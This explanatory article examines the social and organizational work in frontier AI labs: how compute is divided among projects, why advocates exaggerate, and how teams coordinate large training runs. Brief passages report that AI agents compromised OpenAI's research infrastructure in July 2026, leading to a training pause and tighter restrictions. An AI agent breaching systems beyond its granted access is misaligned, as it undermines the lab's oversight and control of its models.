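# Social and organizational work inside frontier AI research labs

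## What counts as social and organizational work in an AI lab?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Researchers at these labs write software and run experiments. Their social and organizational work consists of arguing for ideas, competing for and allocating computers, combining the work of hundreds of people into one model, and choosing which questions to pursue. This work has become a subject in its own right because AI systems now do much of the coding and experimenting, but they can take over AI research as a whole only if they can also do the rest of the job.

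Compute is the computing power, mostly specialized chips, that a lab uses to train, test and run its models. A training run is one continuous process that produces or improves a model. Most are small experiments. The run that produces a flagship model, the most capable one a lab offers, can use much of the lab's compute for weeks or months. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster.

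### How an idea reaches the flagship model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research and development as a sequence of four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), run the experiments, and analyze the results, which suggest new ideas. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their own work similarly, as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. Implementing a hypothesis took longer than forming one, though six of them stressed the importance of planning.

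A hypothetical example shows where research starts to depend on other people. A researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training data included more worked solutions to physics problems. She trains two small models, one with the extra data and one without, and compares their scores on a set of test questions. This takes few chips and hardly anyone's permission. But an improvement in a small model can vanish in a large one, so she needs to repeat the test at a larger scale, using compute that other teams also want. If the gain holds, she still has to get the new data into the flagship run, along with many changes that other people are proposing, some of which may interact badly with hers.

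OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes that route from a lab's point of view. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

The loop of hypothesis, experiment and result describes a single project. A lab runs many such loops at once, and they all use the same chips and contribute to the same flagship model. Most of the social work comes from that sharing, so a description of one researcher's project tends to leave it out.

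### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public attempt to describe the whole job of AI research and development. Denain, Kwon and Ho objected that forecasts of when AI will automate AI research extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute growth or the length of the software tasks that AI can finish. Finishing a well-defined coding task is very different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

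Economists who study automation usually start from a US database, O\*NET, that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. Its nearest match to a frontier researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task under that heading is to analyze problems in order to develop solutions involving hardware and software. That could describe almost anything an engineer does. So Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled a list of their own from earlier literature and brainstorming. It has over sixty tasks in six phases:

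- **Decide:** what to work on, what to continue, and where to allocate resources.
- **Design:** research ideas and engineering specifications.
- **Build:** code and datasets.
- **Run:** training and evaluation runs, the hardware beneath them, and the service that delivers models to users.
- **Analyze:** experiments, models, deployments and work from outside the lab.
- **Communicate:** findings, feedback, status and decisions.

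The short descriptions follow OpenAI, which later sorted the output of its own coding agents under the same headings. Each phase splits into subcategories and each subcategory into tasks. "Run", for example, covers monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and well used, and keeping the public service stable. The three authors split a task when they thought AI would automate two parts of it at very different times. They split tasks especially finely where the work calls for "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire taste.

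The social work happens mostly in the first and last phases. The News International's *OpenAI's own data shows AI automates execution, not decisions* (2026) lists some of the decisions that OpenAI counted separately: what to focus on, how to assign compute and staff, and whether to continue or stop a piece of work. These decisions determine how other people will use their time and chips, but don't themselves produce a program or a dataset. The "communicate" phase includes tasks such as writing a memo on an experiment's main results, reporting on a project's status, or giving a colleague feedback. At OpenAI, several teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble, and researchers ask other teams for technical help in a shared internal channel.

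These categories only roughly separate social and organizational work from technical work. Monitoring a training run is technical work until something goes wrong and someone has to decide whether to stop a run that other teams are waiting for. Writing an engineering specification belongs to "design", but a specification that two teams share is also an agreement between them. Counting only the tasks under "decide" and "communicate" would therefore understate how much of the job involves other people.

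### The 0 to 5 scale

Denain, Kwon and Ho gave every task an automation level from 0 to 5, based on how much of it they thought current AI systems did. The right-hand column below applies the scale to an invented case, an engineer who monitors a training run.

| Level | AI's part in the task | The engineer and the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | She watches the charts alone |
| 1 | An occasional convenience that leaves the work as it was | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
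| 2 | Real help with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI condenses the logs, and she checks the summary against them |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI traces a fault to one machine and drafts a repair, and she decides whether to use it |
| 4 | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | AI handles the night's faults, and she approves what it did |
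| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run healthy for weeks and she rarely looks |

The three authors call their ratings "quite subjective" and suggest that internal benchmarks could one day replace them. The newsletter that carried the piece attributes its views to them alone, not to Epoch AI as a whole. The ratings describe the AI systems of June 2026, which newer ones have since overtaken.

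Social tasks are probably the hardest to place on the scale. Anyone can check whether an AI system repaired a program, but the rating of a social task depends on who really made the decision, and the record may not show that. Suppose a manager asks an AI system which of two projects should get more chips and approves its answer after a glance. On paper this is level 4, since a person approved the output. If the manager would have approved any answer, it is closer to level 5. Standard tests are little help because, as Chan and colleagues point out, benchmarks of AI research concentrate on software engineering and largely omit generating and ranking ideas.

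### Four kinds of work

*Persuading* means getting colleagues to accept a claim or back a proposal. The people in charge of the next flagship run have seen promising small-scale results fail before, so the researcher with the physics data has to show them her results and convince them to include her change.

*Allocating compute* means dividing chips among competing uses. If a team studying new training methods and a team testing safety both request the only free block of a cluster, a research lead has to turn one of them down or make both wait. The division shows a good deal about what a lab is really doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things that the public should be able to track: the allocation of compute, the share of research that AI performs, and the oversight of AI agents.

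*Coordinating* means making the work of separate teams fit together and arrive in the right order. If the team that prepares data changes a file format a week before a large run, the team that wrote the loading software has to hear about it in time. Everyone wants the run to work, so the difficulty is knowing whom to tell rather than persuading them.

*Setting direction* means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. For example, a lab might have to choose between continuing with its current training method for another year and trying a less proven one. Researchers often call this skill research taste. *TastyBench* defines it as the intuition and judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. The paper divides it into strategic taste, for choosing the problem, and tactical taste, for choosing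 how to approach it.

One meeting can involve all four, but they are worth naming separately because an AI system might do one well and another badly. For example, it might be good at dividing chips according to agreed priorities but bad at persuading a skeptical colleague.

Some decisions also need formal approval, or authorization, because they are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Deciding to halt work can be similarly important. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In September it reported that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

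### What the problem requires and what human staff require

Denain, Kwon and Ho list what human researchers do today, but they concede that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research, in which case the list would miss what mattered. Even memo writing might become unnecessary if AI systems had other ways of informing one another. So for each piece of social work, one has to ask why people do it.

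Some social and organizational work in an AI lab comes from the research problem itself. Compute is finite, so a chip used for one experiment is unavailable for another. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to the same kind of training on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI cautiously interprets this as researchers finding other uses for compute that they could no longer use on Astra. A staff made up entirely of machines would also have to decide how to use limited compute, choose a direction before knowing which one will succeed, and make the parts of a large training run compatible.

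Other social work arises because the researchers are human. They have careers, so someone whose promotion depends on a project has a reason to present it favorably and to resist ending it. They also have private information. The person who ran an experiment knows how many earlier attempts failed, but the person who assigns the chips may not. And they have limited time to read and talk, so a lab of several hundred people needs summaries, meetings and managers to get findings to the people who could use them.

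Some of this work depends on what a lab's staff are like, and a thought experiment can show which part. If a lab were staffed by copies of a single tireless researcher who shared everything they learned and cared only about the quality of the next model, they would still need to divide the chips, but they would have no reason to lobby for them. The thought experiment doesn't predict how real AI agents would behave, since they may not resemble these copies.

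Many tasks arise partly from the research problem and partly from the people working on it. The decision to give a project more compute is needed to solve the problem, but the weeks of advocacy before it may come mostly from the ambitions of the people involved. The advocacy can still help if it brings out facts needed for the decision. Authorization is harder to classify this way. A lab may have people decide whether to release a model because it wants humans to remain in control, no matter how well an AI system could make the decision.

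### The argument at stake

Many experts expect that full automation of AI research would speed up AI progress enormously, a prospect often called an intelligence explosion. It therefore makes a difference whether AI systems that excel at code and experiments but are weak elsewhere would be enough to bring it about. One argument says that they would not. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress at the frontier needs social and organizational work. Without it, good ideas would not get the compute they need or find their way into the flagship model.
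2. Doing this work well takes near-general competence, meaning most of the range of abilities that a capable person brings to an unfamiliar job: understanding what others want, weighing evidence outside one's own specialty, arguing a case, keeping a plan together for months.
3. Labs cannot reorganize their research so that this competence is no longer necessary.
4. Therefore, automating AI research needs near-general AI, a system with most of that range of abilities.

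The conclusion follows only if "this work" means the same thing in every premise. Supporting the first premise with how labs operate today means counting everything their staff do, including what they do because they are human. The third premise must then include the claim that this human part would still be necessary after AI systems had replaced the humans. Counting only what the problem itself requires makes the third premise easier to defend but the second harder, since it is less obvious that dividing up chips or checking that two pieces of software fit together takes anything like general competence.

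"Automating" also needs a careful definition. If it means level 5 on every task, AI systems must do all the persuading, allocating, coordinating and direction-setting that remains. If level 4 is enough, a small group of people could keep approving the large decisions while AI systems did most of the research, and the systems might need far less of the competence that the second premise describes.

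## How do labs decide who gets computing power?

A lab divides its chips at several levels. Its leaders first split them between research and customer products. Research leads then divide their share among projects, and somebody has to move chips between projects as work finishes, fails or runs late. Google and OpenAI have made roughly similar changes to this process, with leaders now reserving more chips for the main models and leaving fewer for individual researchers to allocate.

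Even Nvidia, which designs most of the industry's chips, doesn't have enough for its own researchers. For *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*, Goldman (2026) interviewed Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the company's applied deep learning research. His teams' main complaint is that they want more GPUs, the graphics processing units that most labs use for AI. When he asks for them, the chief executive sometimes answers that Nvidia has already sold them. Any chip given to a researcher could have earned money elsewhere, which puts pressure on every allocation decision made below the chief executive.

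### Google's move from credits to priorities

In May 2026 Bloomberg's Julia Love described how Google's researchers get chips, in a report carried by Advisor Perspectives. Until 2023 Google had two AI labs that worked very differently. At Google Brain, researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand. Anna Goldie, a former researcher, recalled that colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. DeepMind, based in London, was more top-down.

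The credits let a researcher test an unfashionable idea without first convincing a manager, but they suited very large models less well. In an interview summarized in Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who once co-led Google Brain, blamed the "Brain Credit Marketplace" for Google's trouble in scaling up language models. His explanation is plausible, because a run that needs twenty researchers' credits can go ahead only if all twenty agree to put their own projects aside at the same time. But this is one former leader's account, and Google differed from its rivals in other ways too.

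Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in 2023 to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's researchers now compete for chips with the search business and with cloud customers, whose signed but not yet fulfilled contracts exceeded $460 billion by the spring of 2026. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has said that Google's leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. That protects Gemini, the flagship model, but not necessarily other projects. Andrew Dai, who left to found a startup, said that Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but that the pool is tight when the company trains a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and some people abandoned their work.

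Dai said that researchers who want more chips often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders can then see the point. Google may want this, but it means that the way a lab allocates compute affects which ideas people propose, and leaders who compare the proposals never see the ideas that researchers dropped.

Labs also use compute as a bargaining tool. When Goldie was preparing to leave Google to start a company, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway, and said her company obtained about as much as Google had offered. Such counteroffers give other researchers a reason to seek outside offers, even if they don't want to leave.

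Most of the people who described these problems to Love had left Google, several partly over what they could work on, and startup founders have an interest in portraying large companies as slow. Google called its process "rigorous" and said it balances the needs of current customers against long-term research. Both accounts can be true, because a company can direct its chips to its most important priorities and still leave a researcher unable to count on having any next month.

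### Ranking 300 projects at OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called allocating GPUs there "pain and suffering". In an October 2025 interview, he said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, then in charge of applications, split the chips between research and products. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, divided the research share. A small operations team took chips from projects that were winding down and gave them to new ones.

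The top level has changed since then. Simo left in 2026, and Brockman took over OpenAI's products along with its core infrastructure, as The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* reported in August. Researchers sometimes complain that they get too little compute, while product staff sometimes say they need all of it. Brockman's responsibilities now give him reasons to favor each side, and the article's reporter, Hayden Field, expected he would not be able to keep everyone happy.

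In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen described how OpenAI divided computing power within research. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects in a spreadsheet after trying to understand each one. Chen saw the resulting allocation as a way of telling the roughly 500 research staff what the priorities were. He also said people were very creative in trying to make "backroom deals" for GPUs.

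Even if the two men had done nothing else for two months, they would have had little more than an hour for each project, so they had to rely on what other people told them. Exploratory work is even harder to judge because it has no finished product, and Chen said that OpenAI used more compute on it than on training the final models.

By June 2026 Chen was trying to direct compute more firmly. He said in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that each of OpenAI's research organizations, such as the one for pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training), had about three to five bets tied to the main research plan, and that OpenAI gave those bets large blocks of compute. Managers, who see the work every day, also got flexible pools of compute, which they could spend on ideas they believed in or use to adjust the allocations from above.

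Pachocki had described a similar discipline that spring, in an interview that Chiang transcribed in full in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. OpenAI explicitly budgets a large share of its compute for the methods it expects to scale best, even when this isn't the most efficient use at the time. Spreading that compute around would speed up many other projects a little, but Pachocki worried that a lab with so many interesting projects could easily divide up everything it had and never do the work it considered most important. When he sets priorities, he looks at the experimental evidence and also asks whether researchers understand a method, whether they expect it to scale, and whether later work can build on it.

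OpenAI has also freed up resources by ending products. In 2026, it began winding down its video app Sora and its Atlas browser and shifted resources to its coding agent, Codex, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. It also combined the product and computing teams of Codex and ChatGPT, so one group now makes trade-offs that two would otherwise have to negotiate.

### How quickly freed chips found other uses

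OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026 showed what happens when one large use of chips suddenly becomes harder. The percentages that OpenAI published (a fall of 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and a rise of 17.2 percent for the others) also reveal how big the shift was. Let *A* be the number of reinforcement learning chips on Astra-class models before the restriction and *M* the number on other models. The chips that other models gained equal about 85 percent of the chips that Astra lost:

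0.172 × *M* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *M* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of these chips before the restriction and about a tenth a week later. The total fell by only about 2 percent.

Within a week, researchers had found other work for roughly six of every seven chips that Astra gave up. They must have had plenty of experiments ready or nearly ready to run. It's much harder to know how valuable those experiments were, since an unimportant experiment can occupy a chip just as fully as an important one. The figures also cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed.

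How quickly a lab can reassign compute seems to depend on what it restricts. On July 20, OpenAI responded to the compromise of its research infrastructure by temporarily shutting down the container service that provides isolated environments for AI agents during training. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Switching to another model probably helped little, because training the other models required the same service. The July disruption also makes the August figures harder to interpret. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the compute for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures, so not all the chips reassigned in August had been used for ordinary research.

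The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* said that the compute in the August episode "moved rather than stopped". That is a fair objection to the expectation that restricting one model will slow a whole lab, but it isn't evidence that the restriction failed at its purpose, which was to confine work on Astra to safer environments. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should cover where restricted compute goes next.

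### The promise to the Superalignment team

A promise of compute is hard to keep when many other experiments are waiting. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI also made a well-known promise to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this effort.

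Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of OpenAI's regular compute budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

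No one had settled how to calculate the share. According to one source, the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023, a team that received 10 units in its first year would be 190 units short under the first reading, 40 short under the second, and on schedule under the third. The promise also referred to compute secured "to date", so the promised amount would become a smaller part of OpenAI's total as the company bought more. If that total had doubled every year, the 200 units promised in 2023 would have equaled 2.5 percent of it three years later.

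The team therefore still had to argue for its chips. After resigning, Leike said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed and said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, but Sutskever did not return to work. The sources thought the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case Sutskever's absence explains less of it. The sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives, but they agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name.

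### Why advocates exaggerate

Economists use the term "influence activity" for effort spent on swaying the people who allocate resources. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed the theory in the late 1980s. In their account, the people who know most about a project often stand to gain in their careers if it gets funded, so they have a reason to lobby for it and to exaggerate. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) discusses influence costs alongside the better-known costs of bargaining. Influence costs include both the hours people spend lobbying and the bad decisions that result.

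Advocacy can be useful, but even an honest advocate can mislead. At Nvidia, Catanzaro said that his team's Nemotron models had won more support as colleagues came to understand the work, which brought better collaboration and "better storytelling". The storytelling may have helped colleagues see something true, but a lead often can't tell from a good presentation whether the project itself is good.

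In an invented example of what can go wrong, a lab has 100 units of compute and three proposals. Each proposal is worth nothing unless it gets all the compute it needs.

| Project | Units needed | True value | Value its advocate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 6 | 10 |

A and C together would need 120 units, so the lab has to fund either A and B or B and C. The advocates value the first pair at 17 and the second at 18. The lab therefore funds B and C and gets a true value of 14, when A and B would have given it 17. It may never notice the mistake, because all its chips are busy, C produces something useful, and nobody finds out what A would have produced.

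Lab leaders can't solve this just by discounting every claim equally. Suppose they know that people exaggerate, so they cut every claim by 40 percent. C's 10 becomes 6, which happens to be correct, but A's honest 9 becomes 5.4, and C still wins. A's advocate will probably exaggerate next time. The ranking would be right if everyone exaggerated by the same proportion, but some people exaggerate more than others, which puts honest people at a disadvantage.

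### Command, markets and fixed promises

Under command, leaders decide, as Chen and Pachocki do when they rank projects. They counter exaggeration mainly by checking the claims. Suppose the leaders think C is worth only 6 with probability *q*, and 10 otherwise. On average they expect C to be worth 10 − 4*q*, so they should prefer it to A, which is worth 9, whenever *q* is below one quarter. A perfect check helps most when *q* is exactly one quarter. Three times in four, the lab learns that C is worth 10 and chooses it. Otherwise it chooses A, for an average of 9.75. Without the check, the lab can expect 9 from either choice, so the check adds 0.75.

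So even a perfect check is worth at most 0.75 to leaders who already know how likely an exaggeration is, although the wrong decision would lose them 3. If checking uses staff time or compute worth more than that, they should sometimes accept being misled. The check may also need compute, and A and B already fill the cluster, so even a small trial of C would delay one of them.

Command lets a leader assemble a very large run without asking twenty people to give up their credits, but its other drawback is that a leader's discretion invites lobbying. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, proposed limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the employees affected but little to the organization. If C were really worth 8.9, the lab would lose almost nothing by choosing between A and C with a simple rule,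 such as first come, first served. Both teams would still care a great deal about the outcome, but the rule would stop them from spending weeks lobbying a manager. With the table's gap of 3, the lab has more reason to let someone judge the case.

An internal market instead deals with the exaggeration by making teams pay for the compute they request. Suppose a credit can buy one unit of value elsewhere, each team cares only about its project's true value, and every team has plenty of credits. Then A's team will pay up to 0.15 credits per unit of compute (9 divided by 60), B's team up to 0.20 and C's team up to 0.10. At any price between 0.10 and 0.15, A and B together buy exactly 100 units and C buys none. The lab gets the full value of 17 without any manager having to know what the projects are worth. C's advocate can still claim that the project is worth 10, but the team would have to pay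 more than 6 credits to run a project worth 6.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If running C would also help its team members' careers, by an amount they value at 4, they will bid as if the project were worth 10. C then outbids A, and the lab is back at 14 although nobody has said anything false. The result also depends on how credits are distributed. If each team has only 4 credits, no price works. A and C can each buy 60 units only at a price of about 0.067 or less, and at that price all three teams want to buy a total of 160 units, which is more than the lab has. At any higher price, neither A nor C can buy, and at least 60 units sit idle. The teams could pool their credits, as researchers did at Google Brain, but then they have to persuade one another. The lab could give more credits to the teams with better projects, but then every team has a reason to lobby for credits.

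Fixed promises remove the reward for exaggerating, at least for a while. If the lab has promised 60 units to A's team and 40 to B's for the next year, it makes no difference whether C's advocate claims 10 or 100. The lab gets 17, and the teams can plan. Dai said this was an attraction of running a startup, because a company that pays for a year of compute knows that nobody will take it away.

But the lab has to make the promise before it knows how well the projects will go. If it promises the 60 units to C's team instead, it gets 14 for as long as it keeps its word, even after everyone has seen that A is better. Teams also shift their lobbying to when leaders make the promise, and more is at stake then because the decision lasts longer. If a new project worth 20 comes along halfway through the year and needs 60 units, the lab gets 11 less by keeping its promise to A. Letting leaders drop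 the promise in such a case makes it less effective against lobbying, since the new project's advocate then has every reason to say that the project is worth 20.

OpenAI's promise of compute to the Superalignment team was weak because the company never specified how much was due each quarter, and the executives who decided whether to provide it were also responsible for everything else that needed chips. A dependable promise would need a stated quantity, a schedule, and someone other than those executives with the power to enforce it.

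The reserve that Pachocki described is a more flexible promise because it commits compute to a type of method rather than a named team. OpenAI can move those chips to a better project of the same type without breaking the promise. Someone still has to decide which methods count as the most scalable, and every team that wants a share has a reason to describe its own method that way.

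## Why do large training runs need so much coordination?

A team that has secured its chips still has to get its idea into the flagship model. The model is a single set of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts a little at each step. Every team's work changes the same parameters, so if the physics data from the earlier example turns out to harm the model's writing, the lab can't remove its effect without repeating part of the run.

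### From the plan to the launch

Suppose a lab's leaders agree to add a set of physics problems to the training data. The data team has to filter the problems and decide how much of the training mixture they get. In a run of fixed length, more physics means less of something else. The architecture team has chosen the model's size and layout partly to suit the chips. Other engineers write the code that splits the model across thousands of chips, and the networking team has to keep those chips exchanging results at every step. An evaluation team tests checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, to see whether it is still improving during the run. When pre-training ends, the fine-tuning and safety teams train the model further, and they will notice if the physics problems have made it answer every question in the style of a textbook.

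The fullest public account of such a project at a frontier lab is a 2025 conversation between Altman and three people who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the conversation, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster of chips was coming. Staff worked on it for about a year before the training run started. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

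Much of the preparation went into making the model and the machines fit each other. The machine learning and systems staff began designing them together six to nine months before the launch. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the run had to span several clusters because no single one had enough compute, and that many streams of work had to come together in a short time. The team also did some very large trial runs and checked that each improvement still helped as the models got bigger.

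OpenAI still launched the run with many problems unresolved, as staff said it almost always does. Solving them all first would have caused a long delay, so engineers kept making repairs while the model trained. Early on, their status tracker showed an estimated run time of about two years, which fell as they fixed problems.

### Changes that work alone and fail together

Twenty proposed changes make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and more than a million possible combinations (2 to the power of 20). A lab can test very few of these at full size. Someone has to guess which changes might affect one another, and the knowledge needed to guess well is usually spread across several teams.

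*No Second Run* (2026), by researchers at SII and Xinxu AI, describes what went wrong in training a 30-billion-parameter model. The model was small compared with a flagship, but the project still went through more than 130 versions of its infrastructure code and 1,053 subsets of data. It was a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialized parts. During training, a penalty discouraged it from overusing some of those parts. In the first pilot run, the penalty was so strong that the work was spread suspiciously evenly across the parts in every layer. In the second, the average across layers looked normal, but the work in two layers was badly unbalanced.

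The cause was a change in the code that computed the penalty, combined with the settings of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. The infrastructure and training teams each had part of the evidence, and the researchers concluded that no single team could have solved the problem. They then changed several settings at once. In the main run, their measure of imbalance in one of the two layers was around 5, compared with more than 14 at the same point in the pilot. They couldn't tell which change had helped most because separating the effects would have taken more long runs. The imbalance later grew again.

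Even judging whether a run is going well can take two teams. The same project gave 23 checkpoints a short round of fine-tuning and compared their test scores before and after. In one group of 13, fine-tuning moved the first-ranked checkpoint to third and the sixth-ranked to first. Those gaps were under a point, and the researchers didn't repeat the fine-tuning to rule out chance. Late in the run, though, scores after fine-tuning rose by 2.4 points while scores before it barely moved. A pre-training team that looked only at the scores before fine-tuning might have stopped a run that was still improving.

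### Who decides what goes in

In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes that labs do only a few large pre-training runs a year, so teams have to fit their improvements into those runs. He thinks a lab can easily hire more people to acquire data or write evaluations, but enlarging the group that makes the final decisions about architecture and data seems impossible to him.

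Places in the run are therefore scarce, like chips, and a researcher whose change misses one run may wait months for the next. Lambert warns against teams forcing their way into the main project, and against including someone's work just so they have "a contribution". His advice draws on off-the-record conversations with lab leaders, so readers can't check the cases behind it.

Reflection, which released its first open model, Beam, in November 2026, described a more formal procedure in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Every launch had an owner, and each main area of work had a "rev captain" who tracked proposed changes and coordinated the criteria for accepting them. Engineers then froze the code by making a separate copy for the run, which they used for every restart. Before committing the whole cluster, they tested the frozen version at a smaller scale and compared its speed, memory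 use and loss (the model's prediction error) with their expectations.

Freezing a run's code lets other engineers keep changing the main code for the next model without endangering the current run. If the run fails, they also know that a recent change to the main code didn't cause it. But a freeze also keeps out fixes. During Beam's pre-training, expired login credentials crashed the job. The fix had come after the freeze, so engineers had to copy it into the frozen version mid-run.

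For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the run with all the fixes it had accumulated. The share of time that went into lasting progress rose from 73.2 to 92.3 percent, partly because the cluster had earlier spent 1.7 days on other work. The earlier share was about 81 percent without those days. Having the fixes from the start would have saved roughly two days, or about 300,000 GPU-hours on 6,144 GPUs.

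### Who responds when the run fails

The chips in a training run work in step, so one faulty chip can stop thousands of others. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,000 GPUs, about one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them and attributed about 78 percent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU problems account for 268 of the 419, or 64 percent, by the paper's own counts, though its text gives 58.7 percent. Smaller jobs fail less often. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job with 1,024 GPUs.

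Software handled nearly all of the Llama 3 interruptions, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. This level of automation was not yet normal; *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted training jobs by hand. By 2026, Beam's pre-training could recover from 103 interruptions in 21.9 days, typically completing a new step within ten minutes. Each restart still took about an hour in total, because the run needed time to get back to full speed.

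Automatic restarts work well when a chip breaks, but they can fail when the problem has another cause. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor that restarted training from a checkpoint when the loss suddenly jumped. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and it recovered only after a rollback to a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. Engineers made such rollbacks by hand when the monitor wasn't enough.

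GPT-4.5's training run had a fault that was easier to ignore, an occasional crash, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps. The cause was a bug in a simple summing function in PyTorch, the open-source software the engineers were using. When they had voted on the likely cause, this explanation got the fewest votes. Fixing the bug also removed several other symptoms that had seemed unrelated. Warning signs are often misleading too. In Lockwood's excerpts, a team member recalls that when the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

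Large training runs need people to be available at all hours. Reflection kept two people on call in 24-hour shifts, with a handoff meeting between shifts and a shared logbook of every failure and how it was fixed. Anthropic has advertised a pre-training job in which the team works "in tight lockstep" during launches and responds to problems that can't wait until the next day. According to the software company ZenML's summary of an Anthropic talk, staff in different time zones cover for one another so nobody has to get up in the night.

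### Fine-tuning and safety

Teams can work more independently after pre-training, because each can train its own copy of the model. Reflection trained one copy of Beam for tasks such as coding and reasoning, and another for safety and alignment, then trained a single model to learn from both.

This postponed some of the interaction until the merge. During reinforcement learning, the safety copy's score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent, but its score for helping with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. During the merge, the refusal score fell by 4.4 percent and the helpfulness score rose by 9.9 percent. The safety team therefore could not know how the released model would behave just by measuring its own copy, however carefully it did so.

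### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people make 45 pairs and 300 people make 44,850. Adding 10 people to the 300 creates another 3,045 pairs.

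Not all of these 44,850 possible links are used, because no one at a lab talks regularly with 299 colleagues. Suppose the 300 people form thirty teams of ten, where everyone talks to everyone within a team but only the leads talk across teams. The teams need 30 × 45 = 1,350 internal links and the leads need another 435 among themselves, for a total of 1,785, or about 4 percent of the possible links. Each lead has more coordination to do, with 38 contacts compared with nine for everyone else.

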